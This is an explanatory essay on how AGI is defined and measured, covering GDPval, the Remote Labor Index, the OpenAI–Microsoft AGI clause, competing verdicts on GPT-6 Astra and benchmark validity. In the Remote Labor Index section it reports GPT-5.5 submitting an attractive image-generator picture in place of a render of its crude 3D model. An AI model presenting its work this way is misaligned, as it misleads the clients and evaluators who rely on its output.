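Surveys of AI experts often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is stricter than the charter's because it requires every task and a lower cost. Aguilera Briones reports a median forecast of 2047, but the experts gave full automation of labour even odds only by 2116. The first question was about tasks and the second about occupations. An occupation is mostly a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording strongly affected the answers. The survey dates from 2023, so the forecasts are old.

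### What the charter leaves open

Nobody can test a system against OpenAI's charter without putting numbers on several of its terms.

Whether a model counts as "highly autonomous" depends on how much human help the tester allows. Suppose a model drafts a contract that would take a lawyer four hours, but the lawyer spends ten minutes, or about 4% of that time, explaining the deal and checking the draft. The model is autonomous enough if the tester allows human help for 5% of the usual time, but not if the limit is 2%.

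To test whether a system "outperforms" people, the tester must choose whom to compare it with, such as beginners or the best in the profession, and decide whether a tie is enough. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives figures for GPT-5.2 on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. Judges preferred its work to a professional's in 50% of comparisons and called another 21% a tie. Counting ties as successes therefore raises its success rate from 50% to 71%. Neither figure accounts for speed or cost.

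"Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. A town might have 60 care workers earning $30,000 each and 40 accountants earning $100,000 each. An AI that outperforms only the accountants can do the work of 40% of the workers, who earn 69% of the wages. The result also depends on whether the tester counts physical work.

If "economically valuable" work means paid work, it includes a nursery worker looking after children but not a parent doing much the same for nothing. Price changes also affect the measure. If AI makes translation almost free, people will spend less on it, and it will become a smaller share of all paid work. An AI could then lower its own score by translating well. A tester can prevent this by using the jobs and wages of a single fixed year.

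Aguilera Briones calls unstated choices like these "hidden parameters" and thinks they largely determine a definition's verdict.

### GDPval

Two benchmarks from 2025 make some of these choices explicit. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

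Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. In one, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to use two investigators' reports and some images to compile a report on an insurance claim. The average task takes a professional seven hours. Other professionals then compare the AI's work with a human's, without being told which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie.

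Patwardhan told Axios that this was "a key way" for OpenAI to measure progress towards AGI (*Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons on 220 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported a score of 84.9% for GPT‑5.5.

These scores partly reflect presentation. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check the layout of its files and correct obvious errors, its win rate rose by five percentage points. An employer would also care about layout, so this isn't necessarily a flaw. Disagreement between judges is more of a problem, since two professionals comparing the same work agreed only 71% of the time. The judges could also sometimes guess which work came from an AI, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

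### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues used 240 projects that people had already completed, buying most of them from freelancers on Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed and the freelancer's finished work. The projects include product animations, architectural plans, video games and data analysis. The average project took 28.9 hours, though half took less than 11.5.

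Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The AI succeeds if most of them think that its work meets the brief at least as well and that a "reasonable client" would accept it. The best system in the original study, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Some failures were obvious, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. However, the team rechecked every success, so careless approvals are unlikely to have inflated the scores.

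Scores have since risen quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's score is still the highest on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which has no results for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Better harnesses probably account for some of the increase. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems had only an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. The latest ones had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two new models had $50.

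### Why one model scored 84.9% and 6.3%

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on most GDPval tasks but failed nearly every freelance project.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals wrote them | Mostly real freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
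| Success | Judges prefer the AI's work or call a tie | The work is as good as the freelancer's and a client would accept it |
| Best score in the original study | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The two results probably differ mainly because the kinds of work differ. Mazeika and colleagues needed projects that evaluators could judge in a web browser, so they left out some work that AI does comparatively well, such as back-end programming. Brand and Burnham note that the remaining projects lean towards multimedia, where models are generally weaker than with text. Someone who read only the GDPval result might expect AI to replace most office workers soon, while someone who read only the other might think it could hardly do any paid work.

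The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as human working time rose. This conflicts with the assumption behind task-length measures such as METR's, that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. A model may fail at a music transcription that a skilled person can do quickly, yet finish hours' worth of programming in minutes.

The standards also differ. On GDPval, an AI can win with a poor piece of work if the professional's is worse, but on the Remote Labor Index, the work must also be good enough for a client. Judging whether work meets that standard takes skill. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator rather than from its crude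 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice.

Neither benchmark includes much of what makes a job hard to hand over to AI. The AI gets complete instructions and never has to question a client or work with colleagues. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions left out some context. Brand and Burnham therefore think that even very high scores would not mean full automation. They expect people to spend less time doing tasks and more time assigning them to AI and checking the results, as many programmers already do.

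A newer test requires models to gather some of the context themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work from their own research organisation, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. But the test had only 11 tasks, and work that meets two-thirds of the criteria may still need an employee to finish it.

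### AGI in the Microsoft contract

OpenAI and Microsoft made some of their contractual rights depend on AGI. According to Hanna and Bender, a leaked agreement between the companies defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

This threshold is easier to check than the charter's definition, but it depends on OpenAI's business as well as its technology. The same system could earn $100 billion if it had no competitors and much less if it had several or if OpenAI charged low prices. A company can also make that much money without AGI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising.

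Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms in October 2025, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

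With the panel in place, OpenAI could not end Microsoft's rights on its own judgment. But the panel's members would still have needed a criterion, and experts who accepted different definitions could have disagreed about the same system. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed.

Two months later they replaced these terms. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would have a licence to its models and products through 2032, but no longer an exclusive one. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and the licence and payments now have fixed end dates. OpenAI said it wanted simplicity and certainty, and a date provides these much better than a disputed definition does.

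### Reasons to test for work

The best argument for economic definitions is that they address what many people need to know. An employer wants to know whether a system can prepare the accounts, and a government planning for unemployment wants to know how many such jobs AI could do. Neither has much use for a score on grid puzzles unless the score predicts success at work. Patwardhan and colleagues add that employment and productivity figures are slow to show the effects of a new technology, because companies can take years or decades to adopt it. Testing systems on work tasks can give some warning of those effects.

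Paid work also supplies a standard that AI researchers didn't invent. Clients had already judged most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index worth paying for. Wages offer a way to combine different abilities into one total, which the profiles of mental faculties lack. But a wage partly reflects how many people can do a job and how well they can bargain. Even if a banker earns five times as much as a nurse, banking doesn't necessarily take five times as much intelligence.

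### Prices, laws and adoption

Critics can object that economic results depend on much more than a system's abilities. A machine that was only slightly cheaper than people at every task would no longer meet the definition of high-level machine intelligence if the price of electricity rose enough. A law requiring a doctor to sign every prescription could keep doctors in work even if a machine always chose the right drug.

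The market can also change when no AI can do a whole job. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study of 49,610 Upwork freelancers by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' ratings, education and experience became less predictive of who got hired, and their hourly rates became more predictive. Perhaps some clients did part of the work with ChatGPT and hired someone cheaper for the rest. These figures don't measure how much of the work AI could do alone.

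Defenders can reply that a definition should depend on what a system can do under fixed conditions, not on whether anyone has hired it. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both take this approach, and Mazeika and colleagues calculate cost savings separately from success. This answers the objection for the charter's definition, at least if "outperform" refers to quality, but not for a profit threshold, because profit depends on prices.

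### Narrow tools and new jobs

A company could in principle build a separate program for each of several hundred occupations. Together the programs might outperform people at most paid work, although the accounting program couldn't write a letter and none of them could learn a new job. The charter seems to allow such a collection because it refers to "systems" in the plural.

One reply is to require a single system that can learn. Nilsson wanted researchers to build general-purpose systems that people could teach to do many jobs, instead of a special program for each, though an employer might not care which kind of system it had until the work changed.

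Paid work changes over time. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of electronic calculators, which replaced people who did calculations for a living but, unlike those people, couldn't learn other jobs. An AI might likewise do all of today's jobs without being able to learn new ones, and the ability to learn them is what matters most on Chollet's definition.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that an AI able to automate all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of the general abilities that people use to learn new jobs. Overfitting means fitting the training examples so closely that performance suffers on new ones. The reply is plausible for today's language models, since a single model, GPT-5.5, did well across GDPval's 44 occupations. But the argument depends mostly on the condition that the system has not overfitted, because such a system can already handle at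 least some new tasks.

Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their test projects private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but a model may still have trained on similar work. A better test would use jobs that first appeared after the model's training ended, and give people and the model the same instructions and the same amount of time to learn each job.

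## How one system fares under the different definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within days, OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia had both linked the model with the arrival of AGI. Others disagreed. Astra is a good case for seeing how much of such a dispute comes from definitions and how much from not knowing what the system can do.

### The claims of September 2026

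Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether the model met the definition. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he closed the briefing with the words quoted in the headline. He was much vaguer about what AGI was, calling it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" in remarks quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he said he expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross "most people's AGI threshold".

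Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, congratulated OpenAI on X and wrote "AGI has arrived" (PYMNTS, *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*). OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. These ties don't make Huang wrong, but he has also used the term inconsistently. He had already claimed in March that AGI had been achieved, using a test about building a billion-dollar company (Fortune, 2026), and in August he called the milestone senseless (TechSpot, 2026).

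The AGI Society examined both claims a week after the launch and found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web disagrees about Brockman and says he used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". Even if he did, nobody could base a test on that phrase. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) which humans were meant and what the AI was supposed to be smarter at.

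### Tests that Astra had and hadn't taken

The Society therefore assessed Astra against tests that others had proposed. Some results were very strong. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Astra also scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, with access to tools.

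The Society had no results from Astra for some of the oldest proposals. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers can't account for. Other proposals on its list need a robot, and Astra has no body. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, for example, a machine has to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

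The Society also warned against crediting Astra with what other systems had done. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proposed proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check.

Gary Marcus, the critic who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had a standard of his own, which he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had published at the end of 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by that date:

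- Four are tasks that they would expect of ordinary adults. The AI has to follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, answer questions about a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- Two need an expert. They are writing persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
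- Four are at the limit of what the best people can do. They are writing Pulitzer-standard books, writing Oscar-standard screenplays, making Nobel-standard discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage, the optimist, pays $20,000 to charity if he loses the bet, while Marcus pays $2,000 if he loses. Ten separate specialised systems would not count. A panel of judges decides the outcome and can credit the AI with a task that would be feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has attempted it.

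On the day Astra was released, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof, which came out a few days later, is very close to the last of the ten, but the clarified rules require success on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

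### A table of verdicts

Some of those who called Astra AGI were using a definition. Forrester, a consultancy, had published its criteria in August 2025, which require software that can learn new skills, collaborate and build its own tools. It puts Astra in the lowest of its four stages, "competent" AGI. The bar for that stage is strangely low for a general intelligence, since the software only has to work well within a specific domain and under close supervision.

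Others had said yes before Astra existed. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI because they could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas treats generality and ability as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks also answered yes in a *Nature* commentary, arguing from clear cases.

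The replies to that commentary on Daily Nous would apply to Astra with little change. Maudlin asked how a system produces its answers and Story asked whether physical tasks count, but a higher score on a mathematics benchmark doesn't resolve either question.

The table applies fourteen definitions to Astra, or to its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. "Untested" means that no published result could settle whether the system met the definition. Turing's game was untested in this sense on 10 September, when the Society published its comparison.

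| Definition | Property | Threshold | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky | Solving hard problems | None stated | 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier | Met |
| Schank | Getting better over time | None stated | What Astra learns in a run is lost when the run ends | Not met |
| Turing | Passing as a person in conversation | Interrogators are wrong as often as when a man plays | Earlier GPT models passed a simpler version | Untested |
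| Legg and Hutter | Achieving goals in many environments | None | Nobody can compute the score | Untested |
| Wang | Adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources | None stated | ARC's games, which have no time pressure | Untested |
| ARC Prize | Learning new skills efficiently | Any skill a human can acquire, as efficiently | Up to 100% on ARC's games | Untested beyond the games |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten domains of mental ability | Full marks in all ten | No published total since GPT-5's 57% | Untested |
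| Burnell and colleagues | Ten mental faculties | None stated for AGI | No full profile | Untested |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Outperforms humans at most of it | 65% of the grading criteria on Epoch's 11 tasks | Untested |
| High-level machine intelligence | All the tasks that workers do | Better and cheaper than people at every one | About $340 for each ARC game, against less than $20 for a person | Not met |
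| Marcus and Brundage | A range of demanding tasks | Eight out of ten | Marcus knew of no successes on 3 September | Untested |
| Forrester | Learning, collaborating and building tools | The lowest of four stages | Forrester's own assessment | Met |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks | The language models of 2023 passed | Astra can do more than they could | Met |
| Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues | Almost all human cognitive tasks | No exact one | They said yes to earlier systems | Met |

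Astra meets four of these definitions and fails two, so the choice of definition can change the verdict. But by far the most common verdict is "untested". The four definitions that Astra meets each have a low threshold or no exact one. Nobody has yet tested Astra against most of the definitions with a high and fairly precise threshold.

Some of these one-word verdicts are less secure than they look. Astra fails the definition of high-level machine intelligence partly because of OpenAI's prices, which can fall quickly, though it would currently fail anyway because it can't lay bricks. The verdict under Schank's definition depends on what counts as the system. Forrester says that Astra's learning "dies with the run", but a company could save the model's notes and give them back to it the next morning.

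### Property, threshold and missing evidence

Minsky and Schank disagree about which property matters. So do Agüera y Arcas and Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI. Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better than they do. Agüera y Arcas cares about the range of things a model can do. The two could agree about everything Astra does and how much text OpenAI used to train it, and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, so more testing wouldn't settle the question between them.

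Stratechery's interviewer similarly suggested that AGI might be a model that learns continuously. Brockman replied that whether a system keeps its memories in its trained network or in a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it can learn and adapt to what people need. On that view, Astra with a notebook might meet Schank's definition. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the notebook a "contortion". Both sides understand how the notebook works, so this too is a disagreement about which property matters.

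Other people agree roughly on what to measure but not on how much is enough. Forrester accuses independent critics such as Marcus of moving AGI's goalposts towards superintelligence. It has a point that the standard is high. An AI must do eight of the ten tasks on the list, so it would have to do at least one of the three hardest, which are writing great books, writing great screenplays and making great discoveries. Hardly any human would pass. But Marcus didn't raise the standard after seeing Astra, since the tasks come from lists he published in 2023 and 2024. A fairer criticism is that he has supported two different thresholds, because *A Definition of AGI* requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult.

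The required success rate can also change whether a system counts as AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business and technology site, says that Astra can work independently for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if the required rate is 80%. If AGI means the ability to do a full eight-hour day's work alone, Astra passes easily at the lower rate and falls far short at the higher one. Two people could accept both figures and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI, because one wants help with rough drafts and the other wants a system that can run the payroll.

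Changing the definition doesn't help either side where evidence is missing. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" and Astra can't, but he didn't name one. Researchers can look for examples without first agreeing on what intelligence is. If someone finds a good one, anyone who requires AGI to match every human mental ability will have to say that Astra isn't AGI. If years of looking turn up nothing, the case for Walsh's doubt will be much weaker.

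The bet between Marcus and Brundage is probably the best example of a dispute about evidence. Marcus is a well-known sceptic and Brundage expects rapid progress, yet they agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They disagree about whether AI will achieve eight by the end of 2027. The judges may have trouble deciding what counts as a Pulitzer-standard book, but the two men can find out who wins without first defining intelligence.

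Brockman's and Huang's claims are hard to sort in this way because neither of them stated a definition. When Walsh doubts that Astra has matched all human cognitive capabilities, he may be contradicting Brockman, or he may be rejecting something that Brockman never meant. Readers can't tell which, so they don't know whether to ask for another test or for a definition.

### One claim under several definitions

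Aguilera Briones carried out a similar exercise in June 2026, before Astra. The claim under examination was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones sorted definitions into families by what each counts as an achievement, then asked whether each family would certify the claim, using evidence from 2024 and 2025:

| Family | Verdict on the claim |
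|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Certified |
| Position on a scale of capability levels | Not certified |
| Profile of human mental abilities | Not certified |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills | Not certified |
| Economic value | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces labour |
| Rejection of AGI as a measurable category | No yes-or-no answer |

The claim held under only one family of definitions. This is good evidence that a definition can decide the matter, but the particular claim made this result likely. It mentions only "many" tasks, so it almost automatically meets a definition that requires good performance on many tasks. The claim also sounds stronger than it is because, as Aguilera Briones points out, it takes the phrase "well-educated adult" from a much more demanding definition, which requires that standard in every domain.

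Aguilera Briones acknowledges choosing the definitions, sorting them and doing the scoring alone, and asks for independent checks. Someone else might have divided the families differently, or judged the economic evidence good enough for a verdict. The table of fourteen definitions above has the same weakness, since a different selection would give different totals.

The evidence has also changed. In the 2025 results that Aguilera Briones used, the best competition entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Astra has since used fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every level of ARC's games. It may still not count as intelligent under the skill-acquisition definitions, but a low ARC score is no longer the reason. So part of the apparent disagreement between definitions in 2025 came from the limits of the systems available then.

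### Whether the verdicts will converge

This suggests the hopeful prediction that the verdicts will converge as systems improve. A machine that learned every human skill faster than people do, and did all their work better and more cheaply, would satisfy nearly every definition in the table. People could still disagree about what intelligence is, as they disagree about what makes a good chess player without doubting that the world champion is one.

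The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has made a prediction that seems to conflict with the hopeful one. He expects definitions of AGI to agree when systems are far from the threshold and to diverge near it. Suppose three definitions put AGI at 60, 90 and 120 on a single scale of ability. A system at 10 fails all three, so the choice of definition doesn't matter. At 100 it meets two and fails one, so the choice does matter. At 150 it meets all three. If ability really did lie on a single scale, both predictions could be true, because Irving's is about systems approaching the thresholds and the hopeful one is about systems that have passed them all.

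Events have fit Irving's prediction fairly well. No definition in the table that sets a threshold would have counted ELIZA as generally intelligent, unless perhaps a very gullible interrogator was the judge. By 2023 the verdicts had split. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared that year that AGI had arrived, but GPT-4, also released in 2023, later scored only 27% on the ten-domain definition. Verdicts on Astra were still split in 2026. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

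This is only one episode, and it has another possible explanation. Several of these definitions date from 2025 or later, when language models were already doing well on many tests. People who disagreed about those models may have written definitions to suit their opinions. In that case the definitions would have conflicted from the start, rather than starting to conflict as AI came closer to meeting them. The older definitions are better evidence. Minsky's and Schank's were both in print by 2007, long before the debate over language models, and Astra meets only one of them.

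There is less evidence for convergence. The ARC results moved the answer under one definition closer to yes in only six months, as we would expect if convergence were beginning. Huxiu goes further and argues that Astra isn't AGI because the debate would have stopped if a system had crossed the threshold. This assumes that AGI means whatever satisfies the strictest critic. Someone who accepts Forrester's or Agüera y Arcas's definition has no reason to wait for everyone else to agree. Critics can also be wrong, and can easily keep arguing after the evidence should have settled the question.

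Aguilera Briones doubts that better systems alone will end the dispute. The philosopher W. B. Gallie wrote about "essentially contested concepts", which both describe and praise, so people keep arguing over what deserves the word. "Intelligence" has several of the features he listed. If it is one of these concepts, some people will raise the standard whenever a machine meets it, and they won't necessarily be confused or dishonest.

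The bigger obstacle to agreement may be that ability doesn't lie on a single scale. Astra can formalise a proof about fluid flow but, without outside notes, doesn't remember doing so in its next session. No person has a profile like that, so people never had to decide whether the mathematics or the memory mattered more. Better mathematics won't change the verdict of anyone who cares about memory. Developers may fix the memory too, and Astra would then get the same verdict under Minsky's and Schank's definitions. But someone who shares Maudlin's view will still want to know how the system produces its answers, and could deny that it is intelligent even if all its answers were right.

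## What benchmark scores establish, and whether research has suffered

Much of the evidence about Astra came from benchmarks, and people who share a definition can still misread a benchmark score. For example, a model can do well on a reasoning test without doing much reasoning. Researchers have recently studied how carefully benchmark authors deal with this problem. Their findings also help to test the common complaint that AI research has suffered because nobody agrees on what intelligence is.

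### From "reasoning" to a score

GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, consists of school arithmetic word problems. In an invented but typical example, a baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 30 rolls, and the model has to work out that 18 are left. Someone who uses such problems to show that a model reasons well has to get from a construct, in this case reasoning, to a conclusion about the model, and can make a mistake at every stage.

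| Stage | In this example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Mathematical reasoning | People mean different things by it |
| Definition | Solving problems that take several steps | It may not say whether the steps have to be valid |
| Tasks | School arithmetic in words | They may be too narrow, or depend on other abilities |
| Score | The share of answers that exactly match the answer key | The model may have seen the answers, or the marking may reject correct ones |
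| Conclusion | The model reasons well | The claim may go beyond the evidence |

Even within mathematics, benchmarks are based on different definitions. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of MATH, which is about problem-solving ability, and FrontierMath, which is about what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A model could do well on one and badly on the other even if neither benchmark is flawed. Some tests of mathematical reasoning mark only the final answer, while others also mark the steps.

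A benchmark's tasks can require abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. To solve the baker problem, a model has to read English and multiply as well as reason. The researchers who created GSM8K gave their own model a calculator for this reason. A set of problems can also be too uniform. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems use easy numbers because calculators aren't allowed. A good result therefore doesn't show that a model could solve the same problems with larger numbers.

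Three invented models show what can go wrong with the score. Parrot's training data included the questions and answers. Skim relies on shortcuts, such as multiplying the first two numbers and subtracting the third in problems like the baker's. Wordy reasons properly but is marked wrong because it answers "The baker has 18 rolls left" and the marking software accepts only "18".

| Model | Official score | Same answers, marked by a person | New numbers, marked by a person | Irrelevant detail added, marked by a person |
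|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 95% | 95% | 50% | 45% |
| Skim | 85% | 85% | 85% | 20% |
| Wordy | 40% | 90% | 89% | 86% |

Changing the numbers exposes Parrot but not Skim, whose shortcut works for any numbers. To catch Skim, the tester has to add an irrelevant number, for example by saying that the baker has 3 ovens before mentioning the trays. Skim then works out 3 × 4 − 12 and answers 0. Wordy has the lowest official score but ranks first once the tester has made all these checks.

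Real models have all three problems to some degree. Bean and colleagues report that models do significantly worse on new questions that resemble GSM8K's, probably because some of the originals were in their training data. Wallach and colleagues cite a study in which scores on math problems depended on how often particular numbers had appeared in a model's training data. The model seems to be using a shortcut, since someone who can subtract 30 from 48 can also subtract 31 from 49, however rarely they have seen those numbers.

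In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared their rankings of models with those from HELM, an earlier large study. On ten benchmarks the rankings mostly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.74. The average was only 0.25 on four others, where models wrote free answers that had to match the answer key exactly. HELM had shown the models a few worked examples first, and Desai and colleagues had not, so the models probably formatted their answers differently. Only three models appeared in both studies, which is too few for a precise comparison, but the multiple-choice benchmarks showed no such disagreement.

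Differences between scores can also be due to chance. Suppose one model gets 85 questions out of 100 right and another gets 88. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference, roughly the size of gap that luck alone tends to produce, is 4.8 percentage points, so the 3-point gap is very weak evidence that the second model is better at questions like these. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and the same gap would be fairly good evidence.

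### What 445 benchmarks left out

Bean and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in published work. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences down to 445 that introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts then answered a list of questions about each paper.

They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring. Of those definitions, 47.8% were of something disputed, such as "harmlessness". So about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition, 37% had a disputed one, and 22% had none. Of the papers, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when they compared results.

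Nearly four in five papers had a definition, but fewer than one in five checked whether chance might explain the differences between models, so a missing definition was far from the most common fault. Checking for chance doesn't require a view about the nature of reasoning. A disputed definition isn't necessarily a fault, because an author can't settle a dispute about harmlessness by writing a benchmark and can only state which definition the benchmark uses.

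These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also stops at 2024 and misses benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

Even a good definition doesn't guarantee that the tasks fit it. Desai and colleagues tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge are different things, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but in this study they often didn't.

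The answers to individual questions showed the same pattern. Desai and colleagues predicted whether each model would get a question right, first using one ability score for both benchmarks in a pair, then using a separate score for each. They rated the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate scores improved the predictions by 0.016 for two reasoning tests and by 0.011 for a reasoning test and a knowledge test. By this measure, the two reasoning tests had no more in common than the reasoning test and the knowledge test did.

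The method can detect a difference when there is one. In one pair of benchmarks, the first tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests and the second tests whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Treating these as separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062.

Desai and colleagues' result means that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning in particular. It doesn't establish that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in language models, because the general factor in models' scores could produce the same result. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't correct for this factor.

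Among tests of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal, a shared format for collecting and marking answers predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. A model that does well on two multiple-choice tests may therefore do so partly because it is good at answering multiple-choice questions.

Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they are meant to measure. In one item from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced about men and women, or it may just be bad at noticing missing information. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with those on other tests of bias.

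### The museum of everything

Complaints like these are older than most of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) took the title of *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* from a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything. It has a room for carrots and a room for things on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They thought it was just as absurd to treat AI's "general" benchmarks as covering everything.

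They mainly had ImageNet and GLUE in mind. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, had become the standard test of computer vision. But its categories ranged from particular breeds of dog to "New Zealand beach", and 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% from China. GLUE was supposed to test general understanding of language. Its creators asked colleagues to suggest tasks, received 30 suggestions, and cut them to about nine, partly for practical reasons such as licensing. All the tasks were in English, and most involved comparing two sentences.

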